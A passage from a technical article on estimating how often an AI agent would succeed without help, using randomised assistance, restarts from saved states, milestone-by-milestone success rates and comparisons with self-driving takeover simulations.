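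In longer runs, the choice of method matters more than the choice of e. With ten decisions and e = 1/2, flag weights need about 205,000 runs for an agent that succeeds half the time. If every act of help adds the same number of points, g-estimation needs roughly 1 + Ke/(1 − e) times as many runs as unassisted testing, where K is the number of decisions. In this example, that is 11 times as many, or 1,100 runs instead of 100. Estimating separate blips for different situations takes more runs, but using a single blip biases the estimate if it doesn't fit the data.

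### When to run the agent alone instead

If the only goal is to estimate V and the agent can safely work alone, unassisted runs are usually the better use of the budget. They need no reviewer and no model of help, and their estimates are at least as precise in every row of the table.

This can still hold when success is rare. If the agent gets each of the two choices right 10% of the time, V is 1%. With e = 0.4, the g-estimation procedure above has a variance of about 0.0126 per run, compared with 0.0099 for unassisted runs. The mixture weights described earlier had a variance of 0.00037 in the same task, but they require the probabilities of the agent's and the expert's actions.

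Randomising help is more worthwhile when the evaluator has several questions. Sawarni and colleagues used the same 2,280 runs to estimate blips for many kinds of tool call and gains for nine policies. Measuring the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the baseline without review. Each further policy would require another 456 direct runs but no new randomised ones.

Randomising help also makes sense when people will supervise the agent anyway. In the earlier example of 100 assisted runs, the expert stepped in on 70. If those runs would have succeeded 10% of the time without help, V is 19%. Suppose the software refuses half of the expert's first requests at random and keeps the expert out for the rest of those runs. The evaluator can then use the refused runs to estimate how often the agent recovers alone, without assuming anything about the form of the blips. With 100 runs,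 the estimate of V has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 100 unassisted runs. A company that already pays for the supervision only has to refuse about 35 requests to get this estimate.

Some requests for help are too important to refuse, for example when the agent is about to delete a customer's records. The evaluator can exempt these cases from the random draw, but the runs then give only bounds on V. If the agent would often reach an exempt case without help, the evaluator needs a copy of the environment where the agent's mistakes harm no one.

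## Restarting the agent from the moment of intervention

To restart a run, the evaluator loads a copy of the environment and the agent's context saved at the moment the expert stepped in, then lets the agent continue alone. The copy includes the action the agent had just proposed. The restart provides an outcome without the expert's help, which is missing from the log of an assisted run.

### Why the first intervention matters

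The agent takes every action in an assisted run until the expert first steps in. If the agent instead finishes the run alone from that moment, the whole run is unassisted. The success rate over many such runs is V, the unassisted success rate.

A restart does the same as the switch, except that the evaluator can do it later and more than once. Let S be the saved state at the first intervention, and v(S) the agent's chance of succeeding alone from there. Then V is the average of Z over all assisted runs, where

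Z = Y if the run is untouched, and Z = v(S) if the expert first stepped in at S.

The evaluator doesn't know v(S), but the fraction of restarts from S that succeed is an unbiased estimate of it.

This formula does not include the intervention probability e(h), so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it, and the formula holds even when e(h) is one. In the earlier login example, the expert always took over after a failed login, so the evaluator could not distinguish agent A from agent B using the logs. Restarts from the failed logins would succeed half the time for A and never for B, which gives the correct success rates of 60% and 30%.

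The expert's reasons for intervening don't matter either, even if nobody recorded them. In the disk-space example, the expert could see that a disk was nearly full but the log didn't show it, so the flag weights gave 68% instead of the true 50%. Restarting from a copy of the server avoids this error because the copy includes the disk. Of 100 runs, 34 succeed without intervention and the expert interrupts 50, 40 of them with a nearly full disk. Restarts succeed from 20% of those 40 and 80% of the other 10, or 16 in all, so the estimate is (34 + 16) / 100 = 50%.

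### Precision and cost

In the example of 100 assisted runs, V = 0.12 + 0.70q, where q is the success rate that the 70 interrupted runs would have had without help. Suppose the evaluator restarts the agent ten times from each of the 70 saved states, and 98 of the 700 restarts succeed. Then q is about 14%, and

V ≈ 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.14 = 21.8%.

The logs alone were consistent with any success rate from 12% to 82%. With the restarts, the estimate has a standard error between 3.1 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on how much the agent's chance of success varies between the saved states. The evaluator calculates the standard error from one number per original run, which is 0 or 1 for an untouched run and the fraction of successful restarts for an interrupted one. Treating all 700 restarts as independent would understate the standard error, because the ten restarts from one state share everything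 that happened before it.

If the agent has the same 14% chance from every saved state, the variance per run with m restarts from each is

0.086 + 0.084/m.

The first term comes from differences between the original runs, which more restarts can't reduce. The second comes from chance in the restarts. With m = 1, the total is 0.170, which equals V(1 − V), the variance of an unassisted run's outcome. They are equal because the part of an assisted run before the intervention, joined to one restart, is an unassisted run.

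The first restart from each state therefore adds much more precision than fresh runs taking the same time. If a restart takes half as long as a full run, 70 restarts take as long as 35 fresh runs but give the precision of 100. The table shows that further restarts from the same state add less. Its last column gives the standard error if the evaluator restarts once from each state and spends the remaining time on fresh unassisted runs.

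| Restarts per state | Extra agent time, in full runs | Standard error, restarts only | Standard error, one restart each plus fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 70 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 350 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Ten restarts per state are hard to justify here if the evaluator can also start the task from the beginning. Even if a restart took only a tenth of the time of a full run, ten restarts would do barely better than the mixture (3.1 points against 3.2). The table also shows the most favorable case for repeated restarts. If some states always led to success and the others always led to failure, restarts after the first would add no information.

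Repeated restarts are more useful when fresh runs are impossible, for example because the assisted runs come from real work and nobody saved the starting conditions. They also measure how much the expert helped. In the 70 interrupted runs, help raised the success rate by about 55 points, from about 14% to 69%.

### What a restart has to preserve

The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the text of a run's history is not enough when there is hidden state, irreversible operations or changing external services. If an account locks after five wrong passwords and the copy resets the counter, the agent gets attempts it would not otherwise have had.

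Existing logs rarely contain enough information to restart an agent partway through a run. In *DoVer*, a study of how to debug teams of language-model agents, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not reuse published records of failed runs because these contained only the agents' messages. They reran the tasks and saved a checkpoint at every step, with details such as the browsing history. Adding checkpointing to two existing agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

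The agent should also restart with the same model version and settings, the same notes and context, and whatever steps and time remained in its budget. Some conditions can't be restored. For example, if the expert stepped in because a website was about to close for maintenance, the website would be open again in a restart the next morning.

The restart must also begin by executing the action that prompted the expert to intervene. Suppose that in the earlier task with two choices, the expert reads each proposal and interrupts 80% of the wrong ones. The agent gets each choice right half the time, so V is 25%. If the restart executes the wrong proposal, the run fails, as it would have without the expert, and the estimate is 25%. If the agent instead draws a new action, it gets a second chance only at choices it got wrong, and the estimate rises to 45%.

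An evaluator could easily make this mistake by using a tool built for another purpose. The basic operation in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is to redraw an action from the same model and continue from there, because it is meant to measure how much the outcome depends on that decision. The randomised experiments by Sawarni and colleagues recorded each proposal before the random draw, as restarts require. If the proposal is missing from the log, the evaluator can have the agent propose new actions until the same expert objects to one, and restart with that action.

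The agent must not have received any help before the first logged intervention. If an expert restarted a server or answered a question in a separate chat without logging it, the saved state already contains that help, and the restarts will probably succeed too often. As with the other methods, the expert must also stay hidden from the agent.

A restart doesn't need to reproduce the original run word for word. To estimate V, it is enough that the agent chooses its actions with the same probabilities as before. Repeating a perfectly deterministic restart would add no information, because every repeat would give the same result. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most likely token, because the order of the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. The system therefore reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

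The evaluator can test the copying on runs that the agent completes alone. Among runs that reach step 20, for instance, restarts from that step should succeed as often on average as the originals did. The evaluator has to fix the step in advance rather than use, say, each run's halfway point, which depends on the run's final length and so may be related to whether it succeeded.

### Restarts from later interventions

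By the second intervention, the expert has already changed the run, so restarting from there does not show what the agent would have done alone. Suppose the expert in the two-choice task takes over at random 40% of the time and always chooses correctly. Restarting each run from the first intervention gives the true success rate of 25%, but restarting from the last would give 29%, because in some of those runs the expert had made the first choice.

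Later restarts measure the agent's success rate with some help rather than none. If the evaluator restarts from the second intervention and keeps the outcomes of runs with fewer than two interventions, the result is the success rate when the expert may step in only once. In this task it is 41%, compared with 25% without help and 49% when the expert may help with both choices. A company deciding how much supervision to pay for might want all three figures.

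Deleting an early hint from the agent's context and restarting from a later point may not remove the hint's effect, because it may already have influenced what the agent did. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied this kind of influence in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. For 1,000 questions, they deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read and replayed the rest of the run, which gave 23,322 comparisons.

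About 36% of the documents were useless to a model that had to answer from that document alone, yet deleting them worsened the run's score, which combined the answer, the next search and the number of turns. Some of the measured differences may be due to chance, because the model was not perfectly deterministic. One document that was useless on its own named the sixth governor of Hawaii, and the agent used the name in its next search to find the governor's party. If an expert had supplied that name instead, deleting the hint after the search would have left the search results in place.

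### Replay systems for agents

Much of the software for restarts already exists, because several recent systems save agents' runs and resume them from a chosen step. These systems are designed to find and repair mistakes, which affects what their success rates mean.

Shah's system redraws each step of a failed run in turn, continues the run several times, and measures how the chance of a bad outcome changes. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step can also appear to help, because the agent then makes all its later decisions again. The system therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. When two mistakes cause a failure only together, it divides responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the others. In a simulated process where two steps were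 equally responsible and a third was irrelevant, the shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, adding up to 0.909 against a correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on simulated processes and mocked tools, and tools with real side effects are outside its scope.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step in a failed run with a corrected version. A language model that has seen the failure proposes three corrections for each candidate step, and the system counts the run as repaired if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

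| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the system determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% | Prediction |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 41.2% | Execution |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 146 | 21.9% | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions) | 335 | 44.5% | Prediction |

In 354 of the 555 repairs, the system predicted that the corrected run would succeed but did not carry it out. Taking the best of three attempts also raises the figure. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 49% of the time. The 42.7% is therefore the share of failures that someone could repair knowing what went wrong, and would be a poor substitute for q.

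Ma and colleagues edit one of the coordinating agent's instructions or plans, then resume the run three times from that point. The resumed runs succeeded in 17.6% of cases on two sets of harder research questions, 27.5% on easier ones and 49.0% on mathematics problems. On the harder questions, about 60% of the edits gave inconclusive results, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. Editing a message is a form of help, so these rates include its effect. Resuming the same runs without the edit would show how much of the success was due to a second attempt.

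To estimate V with any of these systems, the evaluator would have to turn off the correction and keep the original action. Debugging tools start from failures, so the evaluator would also have to add the interrupted runs that succeeded with help. In the running example, these are 48 of the 70 interrupted runs, and without them q would be unknown for more than two thirds of the interrupted runs.

### Simulated takeovers in self-driving cars

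Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem before language-model agents existed. A trained driver behind the wheel takes over when the software seems about to make a mistake, so the collision record reflects the driver and the software together. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimated what would have happened without these takeovers.

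For each takeover, Waymo gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the driver took over, and simulated the next few seconds. It used the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would have given misleadingly good results, because engineers had already used those takeovers to improve it.

The data cover more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained driver on board. In simulation, more than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact. In the rest, the simulated car touched another vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist.

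| | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts, however minor | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the 29 were real collisions that would have been worse without the driver, so the cars had 20 real contacts in all. Counting only real contacts would have given about 3.3 per million miles instead of 7.7. Treating every takeover as a prevented collision would have been wrong more than 999 times out of 1,000.

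Waymo's recordings did not show how other road users would have responded to the software's driving. If the software would have slowed for a pedestrian and the human driver didn't, the car behind never had to brake, so its recorded path runs through the simulated car. Waymo therefore modeled how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions. These models gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

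The same difficulty arises with an agent that exchanges emails with customers, but a simulated customer may have to hold a conversation for hours, whereas Waymo needed to predict people's behaviour for only a few seconds. A learned model of the whole environment, such as the one Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested for ranking agents, has the same difficulty. An evaluator who uses such a model gives up the main advantage of restarts, which is that the real environment determines the outcome.

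Most drives also continue after a takeover, so later takeovers start from positions the human driver helped create. This probably matters little for a car, because who was driving before has hardly any effect after a minute of ordinary traffic. The effects of earlier help last much longer in an agent's files and context.

### Would this particular run have succeeded?

If three of ten restarts from a saved state succeed, the agent's chance of success from that state is about 30%, and estimating V requires nothing more. A developer investigating an incident may instead want to know whether this particular run, with the same luck, would have succeeded if the expert had not intervened.

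Restarts can't settle this, because each one has new luck. In the running example, about 10 of the 70 interrupted runs would have succeeded alone. Even if the agent had the same 14% chance from every saved state, which runs those were would depend on how luck with help relates to luck without it:

| Assumption | Would have succeeded alone: the 48 helped successes | Would have succeeded alone: the 22 helped failures | V |
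|---|---|---|---|
| Help never turned a success into a failure | 20% | 0% | 21.8% |
| Luck with and without help is unrelated | 14% | 14% | 21.8% |
| Only runs that failed with help would have succeeded alone | 0% | 45% | 21.8% |

All three assumptions fit the same logs and restarts. The third is implausible, but more data of this kind could not refute it.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, choose one answer by assuming a particular source of luck. To select among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, imagine drawing a random number gⱼ for each option from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The option with the largest value of

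log pⱼ + gⱼ

wins, and each option wins with exactly its own probability. To ask what would have happened under different probabilities, one keeps the random numbers, changes the p's and picks the winner again. If nobody saved the numbers, one can sample them from those that would have produced the observed choice.

This rule has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The result can change from one option to another only if the new option has become more likely relative to the old one. With two possible outcomes, help that raises the chance of success therefore never turns a success into a failure, as in the first row of the table.

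With more than two options, the choice of rule matters even when the probabilities are known. In one of their examples, four options have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second one occurs. The probabilities then change to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the luck is a single random number between zero and one, and each option occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability. With the stretches in numerical order, the result would have been the third option. With the last two stretches swapped, it would have been the fourth. Under the Gumbel rule, the third option could not have occurred, and there is a 77% chance that the second would still have occurred and a 23% chance that the fourth would have.

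Two groups independently applied the rule to the tokens of language models. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every token, so they can reuse the same random numbers with almost no extra computation. Restarting with the same seed is not enough, because a changed text can have a different number of tokens, which would assign the random numbers to the wrong positions. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead infer the random numbers from a finished text. They found that small differences in tokens quickly add up. After they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, the counterfactual versions of its sentences often also changed unrelated details.

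For agents, shared luck at the level of tokens can be meaningless. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which the agent chooses option 2, hiding from a bear. In a different scene, where option 2 is to face a lion, the Gumbel rule makes the agent more likely to choose 2 again, even though its first choice showed caution. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the action instead of its wording, which requires someone to decide which aspects of the meaning count. An agent's run also depends on luck in the environment, such as which server responds first, and nobody records that.

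V is the same under all of these choices. Oberst and Sontag prove that the average counterfactual outcome over the observed runs equals the expected outcome under the target policy. This is because the random numbers have the same distribution whichever policy is in use, so inferring them for each run and averaging over all the runs recovers that distribution. The calculation therefore adds no information about V beyond what the model of the agent and environment already contains, and any error in that model remains.

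Their own experiment shows such an error. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and learned a treatment policy from records that left out blood sugar and diabetes. This policy scored higher than the doctors' policy under weighted importance sampling, the learned model and the counterfactual runs, but it did much worse than the doctors' policy in the simulator.

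The counterfactual runs helped explain why. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died and the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Blood sugar was not one of the model's inputs, and the model had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops.

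## Multiplying success rates measured stage by stage

Restarting from the first intervention makes no use of what happened after it, although the agent may have done much of that work itself. If the expert fixes a failed login at step 20 and the agent completes the next 200 steps without help, the log records 200 steps of the agent acting alone, from a position it did not reach by itself. The milestone method can use such records. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2024 for testing whether models have dangerous capabilities.

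### The formula and its two assumptions

A milestone is a predefined intermediate result that marks the end of one stage of a task, such as a working login. The evaluator measures how often the agent completes each stage when the earlier stages are already done, and multiplies the results. If M₁ to Mₖ are the milestones and the last one is the finished task,

V = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁).

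An agent that completes three stages 80%, 50% and 25% of the time therefore has an unassisted success rate, V, of 10%.

The formula assumes that every successful run passes all the milestones in order. If some runs succeed by another route, the product leaves them out and is too low.

Multiplying the stage rates also assumes that each stage starts from a state like those the agent would reach on its own. P(M₂ | M₁) is an average over the states in which the agent finishes the first stage, and a state someone else prepared may be easier or harder to continue from. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the "transport assumption" and point out that the stage tests do not check it.

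Both assumptions hold in the earlier task with two choices, where the agent gets each choice right half the time and the expert takes over at random with probability 0.4. In 100 assisted runs, the agent makes the first choice in 60 and gets 30 right. The expert gets the other 40 right, so the first choice is right in 70 runs. The agent makes the second choice in 42 of those and gets 21 right. The product is 50% × 50% = 25%, which is the agent's unassisted success rate. For a standard error of five percentage points, the evaluator needs about 100 assisted runs, compared with 130 for g-estimation and 253 for flag weights. But if the expert's first choice makes the second easier for the agent, as in the earlier variation, the product rises to 34% even though the unassisted rate is still 25%.

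### How much precision the product adds

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so V is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, only about five reach the second stage, and there is a 78% chance that no run succeeds. With 100 trials of each stage, the evaluator sees about five successes in each. Multiplying the two measured rates reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points, and the variance is about 9.6 times lower.

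The two designs take about the same time if a full run always takes as long as both stages together. If the evaluator can stop a run as soon as it fails the first stage, 100 full runs take only 105 stage attempts instead of 200, and the advantage of testing the stages separately is about fivefold for the same number of stage attempts. The advantage is small for easy tasks. With two stages that each have a 95% success rate, 100 trials per stage are only about 3% better than 100 full runs.

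Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never has a higher variance than full runs with the same number of trials N. Their proof uses a first-order formula, which would make the improvement in the example 10.5 times. The exact formula leads to the same conclusion. Writing aᵢ for (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the success rate of stage i, the variance divided by V² is

∏(1 + aᵢ/N) − 1 for the product of stages, and

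[∏(1 + aᵢ) − 1]/N for full runs.

Both expressions expand into the same combinations of the a's. The second divides each combination by N, and the first divides each by N or a higher power of N, so the first can't be larger than the second.

### Sampling the starting states

Physicists and engineers estimate the probabilities of rare events in a similar way. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes multilevel splitting, in which one fixes a series of levels leading up to the event and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper.

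These methods carefully control where each stage starts. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use splitting to study rare failures of wireless networks. They simulate M runs and save the complete state of each one that reaches the first level. They then draw M copies at random from the saved states, continue each with fresh randomness, and repeat this at every level. They estimate the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached the next level at each stage. The procedure needs only a simulator that can stop and resume, which restarts also require.

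Subset simulation instead creates its starting states by randomly changing samples that have passed a level. The standard version, as *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it, sets the levels so that about a tenth of the samples pass each one, and keeps only changed versions that are still past the level. The estimated probability for a level is unbiased if this sampling process has settled into the right distribution. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) likewise proves that a version of splitting with adaptive levels is unbiased when the new samples come from exactly the right distribution.

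In the milestone method, each stage starts from either a human-written "golden" solution to the earlier stages or a state the agent reached in one of its own successful attempts. The second option is a form of splitting. An expert's intervention produces a starting state more like a golden solution.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the product of the stage success rates with the success rate of full runs. They used ten tasks, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. Each task had two to eight milestones, and each stage depended on the result of the one before. The tasks involved running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic problems. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four, and both models are now very old.

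The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times, and the agent had to submit an answer at every milestone. Each trial of a later stage started from a randomly chosen success at the previous stage, with the same text in the agent's context and the same number of messages left. They graded the full runs in two ways, either requiring every submission to be correct and in order or checking only the final answer.

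| Task | Milestone estimate (upper 97.5% limit) | Full runs, all milestones required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 18% (23%) | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 32% (40%) | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
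| Collatz sequence | 67% (75%) | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

When the grading required every milestone, the estimates were close to the measured rates, and only the agent-script task's rate fell outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates fell outside their intervals. Two of these, for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, missed by less than two points, which could easily be chance in 100 runs. The scavenger hunt missed by 31 points and the freon problem by 26.

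The gap comes from runs that reached the right final answer without the right submissions at earlier steps. In some, the agent may have taken a different route, and in others it may have done a step correctly without reporting it. The tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, so the error could be larger on less sequential tasks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a large codebase with several bugs that an agent could fix in any order.

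The evaluator can sometimes avoid this error by choosing milestones that every route must pass. For five bugs, these could be "at least one bug fixed", "at least two bugs fixed" and so on. López and Azarbahram define their levels this way, using a single number that measures how far the system has progressed. But an agent with two bugs fixed could have fixed any of ten pairs, and a single prepared state could represent these pairs badly.

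### One task with two starting points

The agent-script task shows how much the starting state can matter. The agent had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. It completed the first stage in only seven of 100 trials, and the seven solutions were poor. It almost never completed the second stage from these solutions, so the estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. This implies that the agent completed the second stage about 60% of the time from the human-written solution, compared with one or two percent from its own.

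One of the 100 full runs succeeded, a measured rate of 1%, which lies between the two estimates. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. Both estimates fall within it, so the result doesn't show which starting state gave the better estimate, even though the two estimates are very different.

The low estimate does not necessarily mean that sampling the agent's own states is biased. Suppose that one in five states after the first stage is good, meaning it leads to success 70% of the time, and the others lead to success 1% of the time. If the agent completes the first stage 7% of the time, V is about 1%. A sample of seven states has a 21% chance of including no good ones, in which case the estimate is 0.07%. A golden solution that resembles the good states would always give 4.9%. Splitting is right on average, but a single evaluation with seven starting states can be far off.

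The published upper limit of 0.3% doesn't account for this, because it assumes the 100 second-stage trials were independent when they started from only seven states. López and Azarbahram warn that the usual variance formula for splitting also leaves out this dependence.

### When stages share a cause

Prepared states can also give a wrong estimate when a single cause affects every stage. Suppose an agent misreads the instructions in half of its runs and fails at everything, and succeeds at everything in the other half. If the evaluator tests each of four stages with a fresh copy of the agent, each stage succeeds 50% of the time and the product is 6%, although V is 50%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a general two-stage version, in which the true rate is r and the product is r². Starting from the agent's own successful states avoids the error, because those states come from runs where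 the agent understood the instructions.

This matters most when the evaluator uses the product to rule out a capability. In Phuong and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten trials at every stage of a four-stage task. The reported upper limit on the success rate of a complete run was below one in 2,700, whereas forty failed full runs would give an upper limit of about 9%. The first limit is lower because it multiplies four small probabilities, which is valid only if success at one stage does not make success at the next more likely than the tests suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a bound that allows any dependence between stages. For forty failures it is ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, so without that assumption the stage tests give no lower an upper limit than full runs.

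### What the agent reads in its own history

A golden solution usually comes with a history of successful steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how much an error-free history helps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the first experiment, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

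The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. A stage test that starts from an error-free history would therefore overestimate how well such a model does after its own mistakes.

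Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld looked similar. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in such a run was wrong.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But later studies found that seeing mistakes lowered the accuracy of other models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by giving them one or two wrong solutions to a problem, with instructions to check them before solving it. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. On problems from the next year's competition, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from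 94% to 90%, though Gemini lost nothing on the 2024 set. These sets had only 10 and 13 problems, so the small losses may be due to chance. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro saw mistakes in the conversation.

Correcting an agent's history can lower its success rate if the environment still contains the error. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved agents partway through tasks and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. In one experiment, the agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and the new model got 50% of the next entries right. It got 44% right when the researchers changed the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong value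 in the grid. With a truthful note giving the correct value, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with a note that contained no information.

The opposite mismatch can occur when an expert fixes something directly and the agent's history doesn't show it. In a second experiment, the agent had successfully changed a database. The new model completed 49% of tasks when the history showed the change as successful and 38% when it falsely showed a failure. When the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after the false report and 4% after the true one. An unrecorded fix probably confuses the agent less than a false report of failure, but the agent may still repeat the work.

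### Finishing work that someone else started

In several recent studies, one model starts a task and another finishes it, to save money. When the stronger model goes first, its role is much like an expert's. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of handoff on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The weaker model received the stronger model's edited files, with or without the record of how the stronger model had made them.

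| Weaker model (stronger model) | Weaker model alone | Stronger model's files only | Files and full record | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Opus 4.7) | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

Some of the improvement is work that the weaker model no longer had to do, which the milestone method allows for. But the record added about five points for each pair even though the files were the same with and without it, so two states with identical files can give different success rates at the next stage. The stronger models did worse when they continued from the weaker models' work than when they started from scratch. Opus 4.7 fell from 79% to 69%, and Sol from 84% to 68%.

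A model's success rate from a good enough starting point may reveal little about what it can do alone. In *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the large model Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of a set of long programming tasks. When it handed over to the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B after 45% of its usual number of steps, the pair solved 72.6%. In one spectrum analysis task, Qwen failed because it fitted the data in the wrong coordinates. It succeeded from a later checkpoint, where the stronger model had already found and tested the right conversion. A milestone such as "data loaded" would not distinguish these two starting points.

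The starting state matters less if the agent's earlier work leaves behind only the correct result. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a separate agent handled each step of a disk-moving puzzle. All the agents followed the same strategy, so the researchers knew what input each would receive if all earlier steps were correct. This let them measure the success rate on a random sample of steps, and the rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Few tasks that need an expert's help are this regular.

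### Which stages an assisted run can inform

Stages the agent completes or fails before the first intervention count in full. Later stages it attempts alone show how well it continues from a state the expert helped create. These results are useful for V if the expert left the files, the environment and the history much as the agent would have left them, for example by entering a password that the agent could have found in a settings file. If the expert also reorganised the code or explained the problem, the later success rates are probably too high.

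The stage in which the expert stepped in is the hardest to estimate, because its outcome is partly the expert's work. Leaving out the interrupted attempts can make the estimate too high. In the two-choice task, with the earlier expert who interrupts only wrong proposals, doing so gives 69% instead of 25%, the same error as counting only untouched runs. Counting each interruption as a failure would give the correct rate there, but the estimate would be too low if the expert also interrupted right choices.

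Suppose a task has three stages, and the agent completes the first alone in 80 of 100 assisted runs. In those 80 runs, the expert always takes over during the second stage and completes it, and the agent then finishes the third alone in 60. The agent's success rates are 80% for the first stage and 75% for the third, but V could be anything from zero to 60% because the agent never had the chance to finish the second stage alone.

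The evaluator therefore restarts the agent from 40 of the states in which the expert took over, and four restarts complete the second stage. The estimate is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.75 = 6%, with a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the evaluator lets the restarts run to the end and ignores the assisted third stages, the standard error is about 3.3 points. The assisted data add little precision here because most of the uncertainty comes from the second stage. Leaving them out therefore seems better, because it avoids the assumption about the expert's states.

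The choice is harder if the third stage is also difficult. If the agent completes it only 10% of the time, V is 0.8%, and the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with the assisted data and 1.3 without. The evaluator could then run the agent several times from each of the four states it reached by completing the second stage alone, and compare the results with those from the expert's states. Four states allow only a rough comparison, but a large difference would be a good reason not to multiply the stage rates.

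## When the expert chooses among the agent's own proposals

When an expert only picks from actions that the agent has drafted, the run contains only actions the agent wrote, unlike when an expert takes over a stage. Phuong and colleagues proposed this kind of help, which they call expert best-of-N, for tasks where the agent failed even the milestone tests.

Højmark and colleagues describe a method in which the agent drafts N possible continuations at every message. The expert reads them from most to least probable and chooses the first that seems likely to make progress.

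### Measuring help in bits

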